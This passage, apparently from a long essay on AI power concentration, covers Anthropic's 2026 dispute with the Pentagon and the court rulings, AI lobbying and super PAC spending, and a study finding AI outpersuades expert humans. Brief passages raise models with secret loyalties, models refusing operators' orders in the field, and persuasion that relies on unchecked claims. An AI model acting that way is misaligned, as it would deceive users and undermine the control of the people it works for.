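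The ranking of the routes may be more reliable than the numbers because others can check the reasoning behind it. Governments have armies, courts and control over electricity, and companies do not. The ranking could change if the state came to depend on one company for its own defence, or if a company hid its preparations well enough, which is why Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties. An elected leader who wants to use AI against a democracy may need a company's cooperation, because the government may not be able to build the necessary systems itself. A company that refused could delay the attempt for as long as no rival was willing to take its place.

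## 2026: Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, and it made similar agreements that summer with Google, OpenAI and xAI. By March 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models without restriction, and the government had declared the company a risk to national security. The case is a test of whether a frontier firm can restrain the state by refusing to cooperate. The facts are unusually well documented because the two sides disputed them in two courts.

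### "All lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon later received its own version, Claude Gov. The terms of use allowed many uses, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

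Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic can cut off an ordinary customer who uses Claude over the internet, but it had to trust the military to keep to the contract.

According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped its other restrictions but kept the two on lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons, so that restriction could end once the models improved. He objected to surveillance because existing law was not written with AI in mind, a problem that better models would make worse.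 Some agencies, for example, already buy people's location records without a warrant, and a model could turn millions of these records into a file on each person.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all Pentagon contracts for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them.

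Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

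On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### The punishment and the replacements

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he issued two formal designations under different laws.

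Anthropic stood to lose much more than the contract. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss could be at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about what might happen to them if they stayed.

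The Pentagon already had willing replacements. xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified systems earlier that week. *Judge*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), says OpenAI made its own deal hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes and cited existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it would protect against misuse by running its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and staff involved. These limits mostly repeated what the law already required, whereas Anthropic had wanted to rule out certain uses even where they were lawful.

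In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Other critics were unconvinced, and in early March OpenAI announced that it and the Pentagon would add a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said the clause also covered personal data that the government buys commercially.

### Lin's ruling: punishment for criticism

Anthropic had to sue twice. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, has exclusive power to review some designations but generally cannot be the first court to hear other kinds of claim. Anthropic therefore challenged the designation made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in Washington. Before Lin in San Francisco, it challenged the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social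 media. Lin suspended these measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August.

Lin used a three-part test to decide whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She found that the First Amendment protected what the company had said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the measures came the day after Amodei's public statement. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Michael dated the memo 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation.

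The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Its lawyers pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the government acted only after he rejected the contract term. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance during that time. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and might have quietly made a deal afterwards.

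Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government's lawyers produced no evidence for this, and argued instead that AI models are so opaque that the Pentagon must be able to trust whoever trains them. But every developer's models are opaque in this way. Lin found that Hegseth should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply, which could have cleared up the mistake about how Claude works.

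Lin accepted that the Pentagon may pick any supplier it likes, and she did not order it to buy anything. Courts give the government more freedom when it chooses its employees and contractors than when it uses its power to govern. Forbidding private companies to trade with one another is different, because no ordinary customer could do it. At the hearing in July, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

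### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: no hostile intent needed

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation under § 4713 while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing military purchases during the war with Iran. On 25 September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

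Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" broadly, to include simply arranging or controlling how a product works, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. According to a Mondaq analysis for government contractors, this reading means that the way Anthropic trains Claude can be a supply chain risk even if the company never touches the model after delivering it. For example, if Anthropic trained its next model to refuse to choose drone targets, even openly and for good reasons, soldiers could still find that the model refused an order in a situation the Pentagon's tests had not covered.

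The two courts examined largely the same record but reached different conclusions on most of the main questions:

| | Lin, on § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What prompted the designation? | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Did the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure matter? | Yes | No, it was harmless |
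| Could a milder measure have worked? | The Pentagon did not show that it had considered any | The Pentagon showed that none was available |
| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful |

The majority distinguished the two laws, so the rulings can both be right about what each law means. The rulings' accounts of why Hegseth acted are harder to reconcile, though both may be partly right. Amodei's criticism had brought no penalty before he refused the new terms, and nobody had threatened a designation before the dispute became public. The motive matters for other companies because the First Amendment protects criticism more clearly than it protects a refusal to sign a contract. A company that expects punishment therefore has a reason to refuse in public.

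The majority considered the lack of advance notice harmless because hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This reasoning protects a company least when an official has already decided against it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a similar objection from 17 former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines. They regard announcing a decision before justifying it as a sign that the justification is a pretext.

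Henderson's dissent concerned the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She would have ruled for Anthropic, so she evidently thought the definition did not cover the company. She had already strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the same hearing. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and President Biden appointed Lin, but the first President Bush appointed Henderson, so the judges did not divide simply by party.

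Together, the rulings allow the government much less than Hegseth announced in February. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Pentagon. Lin's injunction still blocks the government-wide ban and the general boycott. A company that makes missile parts can therefore use Claude for its payroll, as long as it keeps that separate from its Pentagon work.

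On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*) were confident that the label would not last, but so far they have been right about only one of the two laws.

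The government also appealed Lin's temporary March order. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* noted that the government could also appeal her final ruling.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government argues that elected officials must be able to rely on the tools they send soldiers to war with. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But if the military depends on a company, he objects to that company reserving control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then cannot be sure what the product will do. Michael gave the court an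 example, claiming that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. During a missile attack, there might be no time for such a call.

Anthropic disputes that it wanted any role in operations. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei said that the two exclusions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The D.C. Circuit was also concerned that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military mission overseas. Lin noted that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, that Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

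The argument from democratic authority gives the Pentagon a persuasive reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why an unrelated business should have to stop using Claude. The argument is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. Under an "all lawful uses" standard, the executive's own lawyers, rather than the people's representatives, usually decide first what is lawful, and people whom an agency watches in secret can rarely challenge that decision in court. If the government misuses its surveillance powers against opponents, the next election may not be a fair test of whether voters approve.

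Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House before he joined OpenAI, defended Anthropic on grounds of property and contract, and was among those who filed a brief supporting it. He thought the Pentagon was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms and end the relationship. But he argued that by trying to ruin the company instead, the Pentagon was in effect warning all businesses that they could keep their property only if they accepted the government's terms. His argument is close to Friedman's, since private wealth cannot offset the power of the state if the state can take it from anyone who refuses a request.

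American law does not give owners an absolute right to refuse the military, as the Defense Production Act shows, and this is a difficulty for Ball. The right to refuse also belongs to companies with worse motives, such as one that withholds a system to please a foreign investor. Ball can reply that in such cases the government should use the laws that exist for that purpose, with the safeguards Congress attached to them, or buy from someone else.

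Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that laws and contracts protect an owner only as long as someone with enough power is willing to enforce them. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasoned that if AI is that powerful, any government will force the company to submit, or destroy it, rather than let a private executive decide how its armed forces may use the technology. He also objected that nobody had elected Amodei.

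Thompson argues that as a company's product becomes more valuable, the state has a stronger reason to take control, even though the company might seem harder to bully. The events of 2026 support him only in part. The government tried to break Anthropic's business, but a judge blocked most of the attempt within a month, and officials obeyed her order well enough for the company to keep growing. On 19 November Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the most that any company has raised by going public. Thompson could answer that Claude is not yet as powerful as a nuclear weapon, and that the government might ignore the judge if it believed Claude was.

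The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted people's privacy to be protected by law rather than by agreements between a few executives and officials. Anthropic's exclusion covered only its own models, and the company could have dropped it at any time for a better contract. A law would also bind OpenAI and xAI, and would remain in force if Amodei lost his job. The foundation still joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, since it could oppose punishing a company for defending people's privacy without wanting them to rely on that company.

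The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that a corporate constitution cannot bind the state. Anthropic's "constitution" is a document, published in January 2026, that describes the values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it to train its general models, can revise it, and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Even a model that followed the document perfectly would only have refused the Pentagon's requests, and the Pentagon could have taken them to another company. A national constitution can restrain a government because judges, officials and soldiers are prepared to act on it. Lin relied on the First and Fifth Amendments, and would have had no power to enforce a rule that Anthropic had written for Claude.

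### Why one refusal was not a veto

The earlier calculation about refusal helps to explain the outcome. It used an invented figure: if each of the four suppliers independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, all four would refuse about 6 per cent of the time. Once Anthropic had refused, the chance that the other three would also refuse would be 12.5 per cent. xAI had already agreed by the time the deadline passed, so Anthropic could no longer stop the Pentagon from obtaining a model on the Pentagon's terms.

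Punishing one company can also make the others less likely to refuse. Suppose fear reduces each of the three remaining suppliers' chance of refusing from 50 to 20 per cent. The chance that all three refuse then falls from 12.5 to 0.8 per cent. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or a hearing, and the former officials warned the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". A government might therefore gain more from making an example of Anthropic than from the two uses it had asked for.

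The other companies' models were not perfect substitutes. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, which suggests that it could not replace the model immediately. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing a CNBC report, says that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic did not use this dependence as a threat. It had refused only two uses and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, so the dispute does not show what would happen if a frontier firm withdrew entirely during a war.

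A second product strengthened Anthropic's position. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The White House held talks with Amodei that month about working together, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The government was seeking Anthropic's help while describing the company in court as a danger. For a short time there may have been no adequate substitute for Mythos, and a single refusal has the greatest effect when no substitute exists.

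Even so, Anthropic did not get the label removed. In a television interview on 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, Michael said it was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a much broader description than the two exclusions in the court record. Anthropic had given officials access to Mythos for defensive work, and a company that markets itself as responsible would find it hard to withhold a tool for protecting hospitals and power stations. Companies often cannot refuse everything they are free to refuse in theory without harming the public or their own reputation.

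### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal drew attention to a contract term that officials and companies might otherwise have settled in private. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days. The most concrete result may be the surveillance clause added to OpenAI's contract. Anthropic could not keep its own exclusion, but the public argument it started seems to have helped add a similar limit to the contract of a rival that had accepted "all lawful purposes". The timing suggests that criticism produced the clause, although OpenAI might have negotiated something similar anyway. The clause covers only intentional surveillance, and outsiders have little means of checking whether the Pentagon obeys it.

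Lin's ruling gives companies some assurance that they can criticise the government during a negotiation without losing unrelated business, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusal riskier than it was before Anthropic sued. Mondaq warns contractors that ordinary training, safety measures and contractual limits on use can now count as "manipulation" if they might disrupt the government's work. Anthropic likewise argues in its petition for a rehearing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any contractor. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, a smaller AI company may decide that setting its own limits is too risky.

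Anthropic could keep fighting because most of its income came from customers other than the Pentagon. That income served as the company's independent livelihood, and Hegseth's boycott was an attempt to take it away. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has tested. A start-up whose only large customer was the Pentagon would probably have had to give in before Lin's first order, which came four weeks after the blacklisting.

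Many people outside the company also took its side. The filings in the D.C. Circuit include briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and associations whose members compete with Anthropic. The Clearinghouse lists only one outside brief supporting the government, which Thayer filed. Anthropic's supporters could tell the judges how the case might affect others, though they could not replace the Pentagon's business or overturn its decision. Lin cited several such briefs when she found that the measures would discourage speech.

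Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, and 38 people who work on AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Their support could matter because a government that needs only one willing company may still need hundreds of that company's engineers, and the few people with the right skills are harder to replace than a supplier. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the Pentagon agreement. Her resignation did not stop OpenAI from supplying the military, but a large group of engineers who refused together could delay a project their employer had agreed to.

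## 2023 to 2026: AI firms, civil society organisations and elections

Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation was one of several attempts by employees to influence an AI company from inside. Journalists, academics, campaigners and voters try to influence these companies from outside, but many of them now use the companies' products or take money from their owners. Some of the resulting harm comes from having so few companies, but the rest would occur even if AI had many more owners.

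### Employees who object

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Few regulators could have forced such a quick reversal. But the staff used their power to reinstate an executive whom the board was supposed to oversee, and many of them stood to gain from a share sale that his departure had put in doubt.

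An employee who objects alone is in a weaker position. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The company dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal.

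Since January 2026, a California law has barred large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. It would probably not protect an engineer who publicly criticised a lawful surveillance contract.

OpenAI employees also seem to have changed how Greg Brockman, the company's president and one of its founders, spent his own money. Brockman had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict regulation of AI. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, he dropped a plan to give another $25 million amid "massive pushback" from staff, after the group helped defeat a New York politician.

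Objecting alone is riskier for employees when there are few frontier firms. A specialist who quits has only a handful of other frontier employers, and they may all prefer someone less likely to object.

Personal wealth can also make employees more independent, as land did for Harrington's farmers. Anthropic's share sale will make many of its staff millionaires, but KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, they have a financial reason not to say anything that might lower the share price.

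### Lobbyists and super PACs

Anthropic first registered to lobby the American government in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) put its spending in the third quarter of that year at $50,000 or more. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia each spent a record amount on lobbying that quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) calculates a combined total of $5.79 million from their filings, while the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, puts it at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods.

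OpenAI's subjects included antitrust protection for competitors that share information. This protection could help companies warn one another about dangerous models, but it could also help a few firms act together against everyone else.

Many organisations besides the frontier firms lobby in Washington. Meta alone spent $5.1 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites Financial Times research showing that more than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025. This fits McCarty and Shahshahani's finding that large firms do not crowd others out of lobbying, although a count of organisations does not show whom officials listened to.

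The companies' leaders and investors spent far more on elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections, and NDTV Profit gives their spending and results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Greg Brockman and his wife, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
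| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Such a gift can still help a campaign indirectly by freeing other donors' money for it.

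Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the spending went to primaries, in which parties choose their candidates.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost. Groups linked to Leading the Future also backed a losing candidate, spending between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in South Carolina, a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. In Florida the network spent over $2 million on advertisements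 for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

Some losing candidates blame super PAC spending for their defeat. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026). However, advertising rarely moves votes by close to 30 points, so he might have lost anyway.

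The spending may have more effect on politicians who want to avoid Bores's fate. Election results don't show when a legislator decides not to write an AI bill. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reported that New York's governor was considering weakening Bores's bill shortly after the first ads against him, though the timing does not prove that the ads influenced her.

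Voters also had trouble seeing what the money was for. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* reports that the advertisements usually avoided AI. Those aimed at Democrats said the candidate would stand up to Trump, while those aimed at Republicans said Trump had endorsed the candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) says the network passed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. The advocacy group Demand Progress exposed some of the spending by using official filings to build a public website that tracks it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

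Voters were the strongest counterweight. In an exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, had nearly $400,000 in July, while Leading the Future had about $31 million. Guardrails Alliance eventually spent over $1 million against two candidates for the House of Representatives, and both lost.

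The industry's donors can still succeed without majority public support if they only want to stop new laws. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, an AI bill needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A few friendly senators may therefore be more useful to opponents of regulation than to its supporters.

Most of the harm from political money comes from large fortunes and permissive election law, and would remain if AI had many more owners. Splitting OpenAI into five companies, for example, would leave its investors just as rich. The cryptocurrency industry has many more firms than frontier AI, yet its super PAC spent $166 million. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes a frontier AI developer, spent more than $445 million, about four times as much as the two AI networks together.

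Concentration narrows the range of causes that rich backers support. Supporters of stricter safety rules got funding from Anthropic, as Friedman might have hoped. But as Waldman would have expected, neither network was likely to fund a campaign to break up the AI companies, since both promote AI and rely largely on money from the technology industry.

### Gifts to charities and newsrooms

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026. The foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024 but planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the November share sale. The historian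 Benjamin Soskis cautions that few technology executives have given away their fortunes.

In October the foundation announced grants totalling $50 million to 163 nonprofits, including local news organisations. The average grant was about $307,000, which could pay for several reporters at a small newspaper. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says recipients may spend the money as they wish and need not use any particular AI product.

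Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. It has given newsrooms $25 million in cash, many times more than Microsoft or Google. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, does not want journalists to vet donors for their politics or business practices, but he advises caution about OpenAI. A newspaper whose grant leaves it free to investigate OpenAI may still worry about whether the grant will be renewed. This danger is hard to measure because readers never see the stories an editor decides not to pursue.

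OpenAI has also put legal pressure on critics. In 2025, during its court battle with Musk, it sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its opponents. Encode, a group with three full-time staff that had campaigned for California's AI safety law, said its subpoena also demanded private messages about the law. Sending a subpoena is a minor expense for OpenAI, but answering one can take up much of a three-person group's time.

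Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024, so a donor who gives $1 billion a year will not make civil society as a whole dependent on that money. Small fields such as AI safety research and local journalism are more likely to become dependent on one donor, so the number of independent AI donors matters more there.

### Fewer visits to newspapers

Google often shows an AI-written summary above its search results. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because searches that produce them may differ from other searches.

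More than 2,500 news sites received about a third fewer visits from Google search in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Changes in how Google ranks pages or in what people want to read may explain part of the fall.

Newspapers lose advertising and subscriptions when people stop visiting their websites, and associations lose a way to find members. A tenant who asks a chatbot about damp may get advice taken from a tenants' association's website without learning that the association exists. Answering each person privately does not bring people together in the way Tocqueville said newspapers did.

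Personal agents are AI systems that can send emails, buy things and make reservations for their users. Von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, discusses them in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*. He expects agents to tailor news to each user's preferences and prejudices, and publishers could lose still more traffic and advertising as a result. He thinks people will find an agent much harder to leave than a chatbot once it has data on their habits and access to their bank account, calendar and email. He accepts that the market for agents is still competitive. Many of the harms he describes are only beginning to emerge.

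Publishers would lose many visits even if there were a thousand AI companies, because any good summary saves the reader a click. Concentration has more effect on what publishers can do about the loss. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025, saying it could not keep its articles out of Google's summaries without damaging its place in the search results. A publisher that blocked Google would lose about nine tenths of its search visitors, whereas if ten search engines had equal shares, it could block one that refused to pay and lose a tenth.

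### Universities and independent testing

In 2024 Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 chips for AI research, which is large by academic standards. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 5,800 such clusters, Epoch AI estimates. Industry has also taken a growing share of new researchers. About 70 per cent of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson.

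University researchers can still pay to test a company's model, but the company can withdraw it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that about 100 academic papers had used. The shutdown would have made it impossible to repeat their experiments. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept the model available to them.

Companies can also cut off researchers whose work they dislike. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, and said it was protecting users' privacy. In 2024 more than 100 AI researchers asked companies to promise not to suspend people for testing models' safety in good faith.

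A lack of independent data affects research beyond computer science. Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 people for *AI and Democracy*, mostly from foundations, research centres and campaign groups. Many said that companies dominate the data on how AI affects jobs and that credible independent sources were not available. The interviewees included no venture capitalists and few allies of the Trump administration, so their agreement partly reflects who they were.

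Universities would struggle to afford frontier research whoever owned the companies, because the chips are expensive. But closed ownership lets a company withdraw a model or forbid a test, and this power matters more when researchers have few models to choose from. Open-weight models solve this problem for much academic work, but not for researchers who want to know whether a company's newest model is dangerous before it goes on sale.

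Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute can sometimes test models before release and pay for studies that few universities could afford. But researchers then depend on the state instead of AI firms, and the state has its own reasons to keep some results secret.

### Can AI out-argue professional campaigners?

The institute supported the largest comparison so far between AI and expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI model or a person, either of which argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants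 whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
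| AI models | About 13 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

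In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

In follow-ups five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

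These results do not show that AI can swing an election. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure votes, and they paid volunteers to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Most voters would not give a stranger that much time. If 2 per cent of an electorate had such a conversation, average opinion would move by about a quarter of a point at first and by 0.04 points several months later. Opposing campaigns would also use AI. The effect could be larger if people talked to a persuasive chatbot every week, but the study did not test repeated conversations.

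Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns might get better models than poor campaigns do. Even with equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. This second danger depends on how few suppliers there are. The danger from unequal access may be smaller than it looks, because an advantage based on speed and volume does not obviously require the newest model. An open-weight model might provide much of that advantage, though the experiments used only closed models from four American companies.

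Other researchers cannot fully check the conversations, because the published data include only 24 examples. The institute does not allow the rest to be shared because they contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

### What small groups have gained

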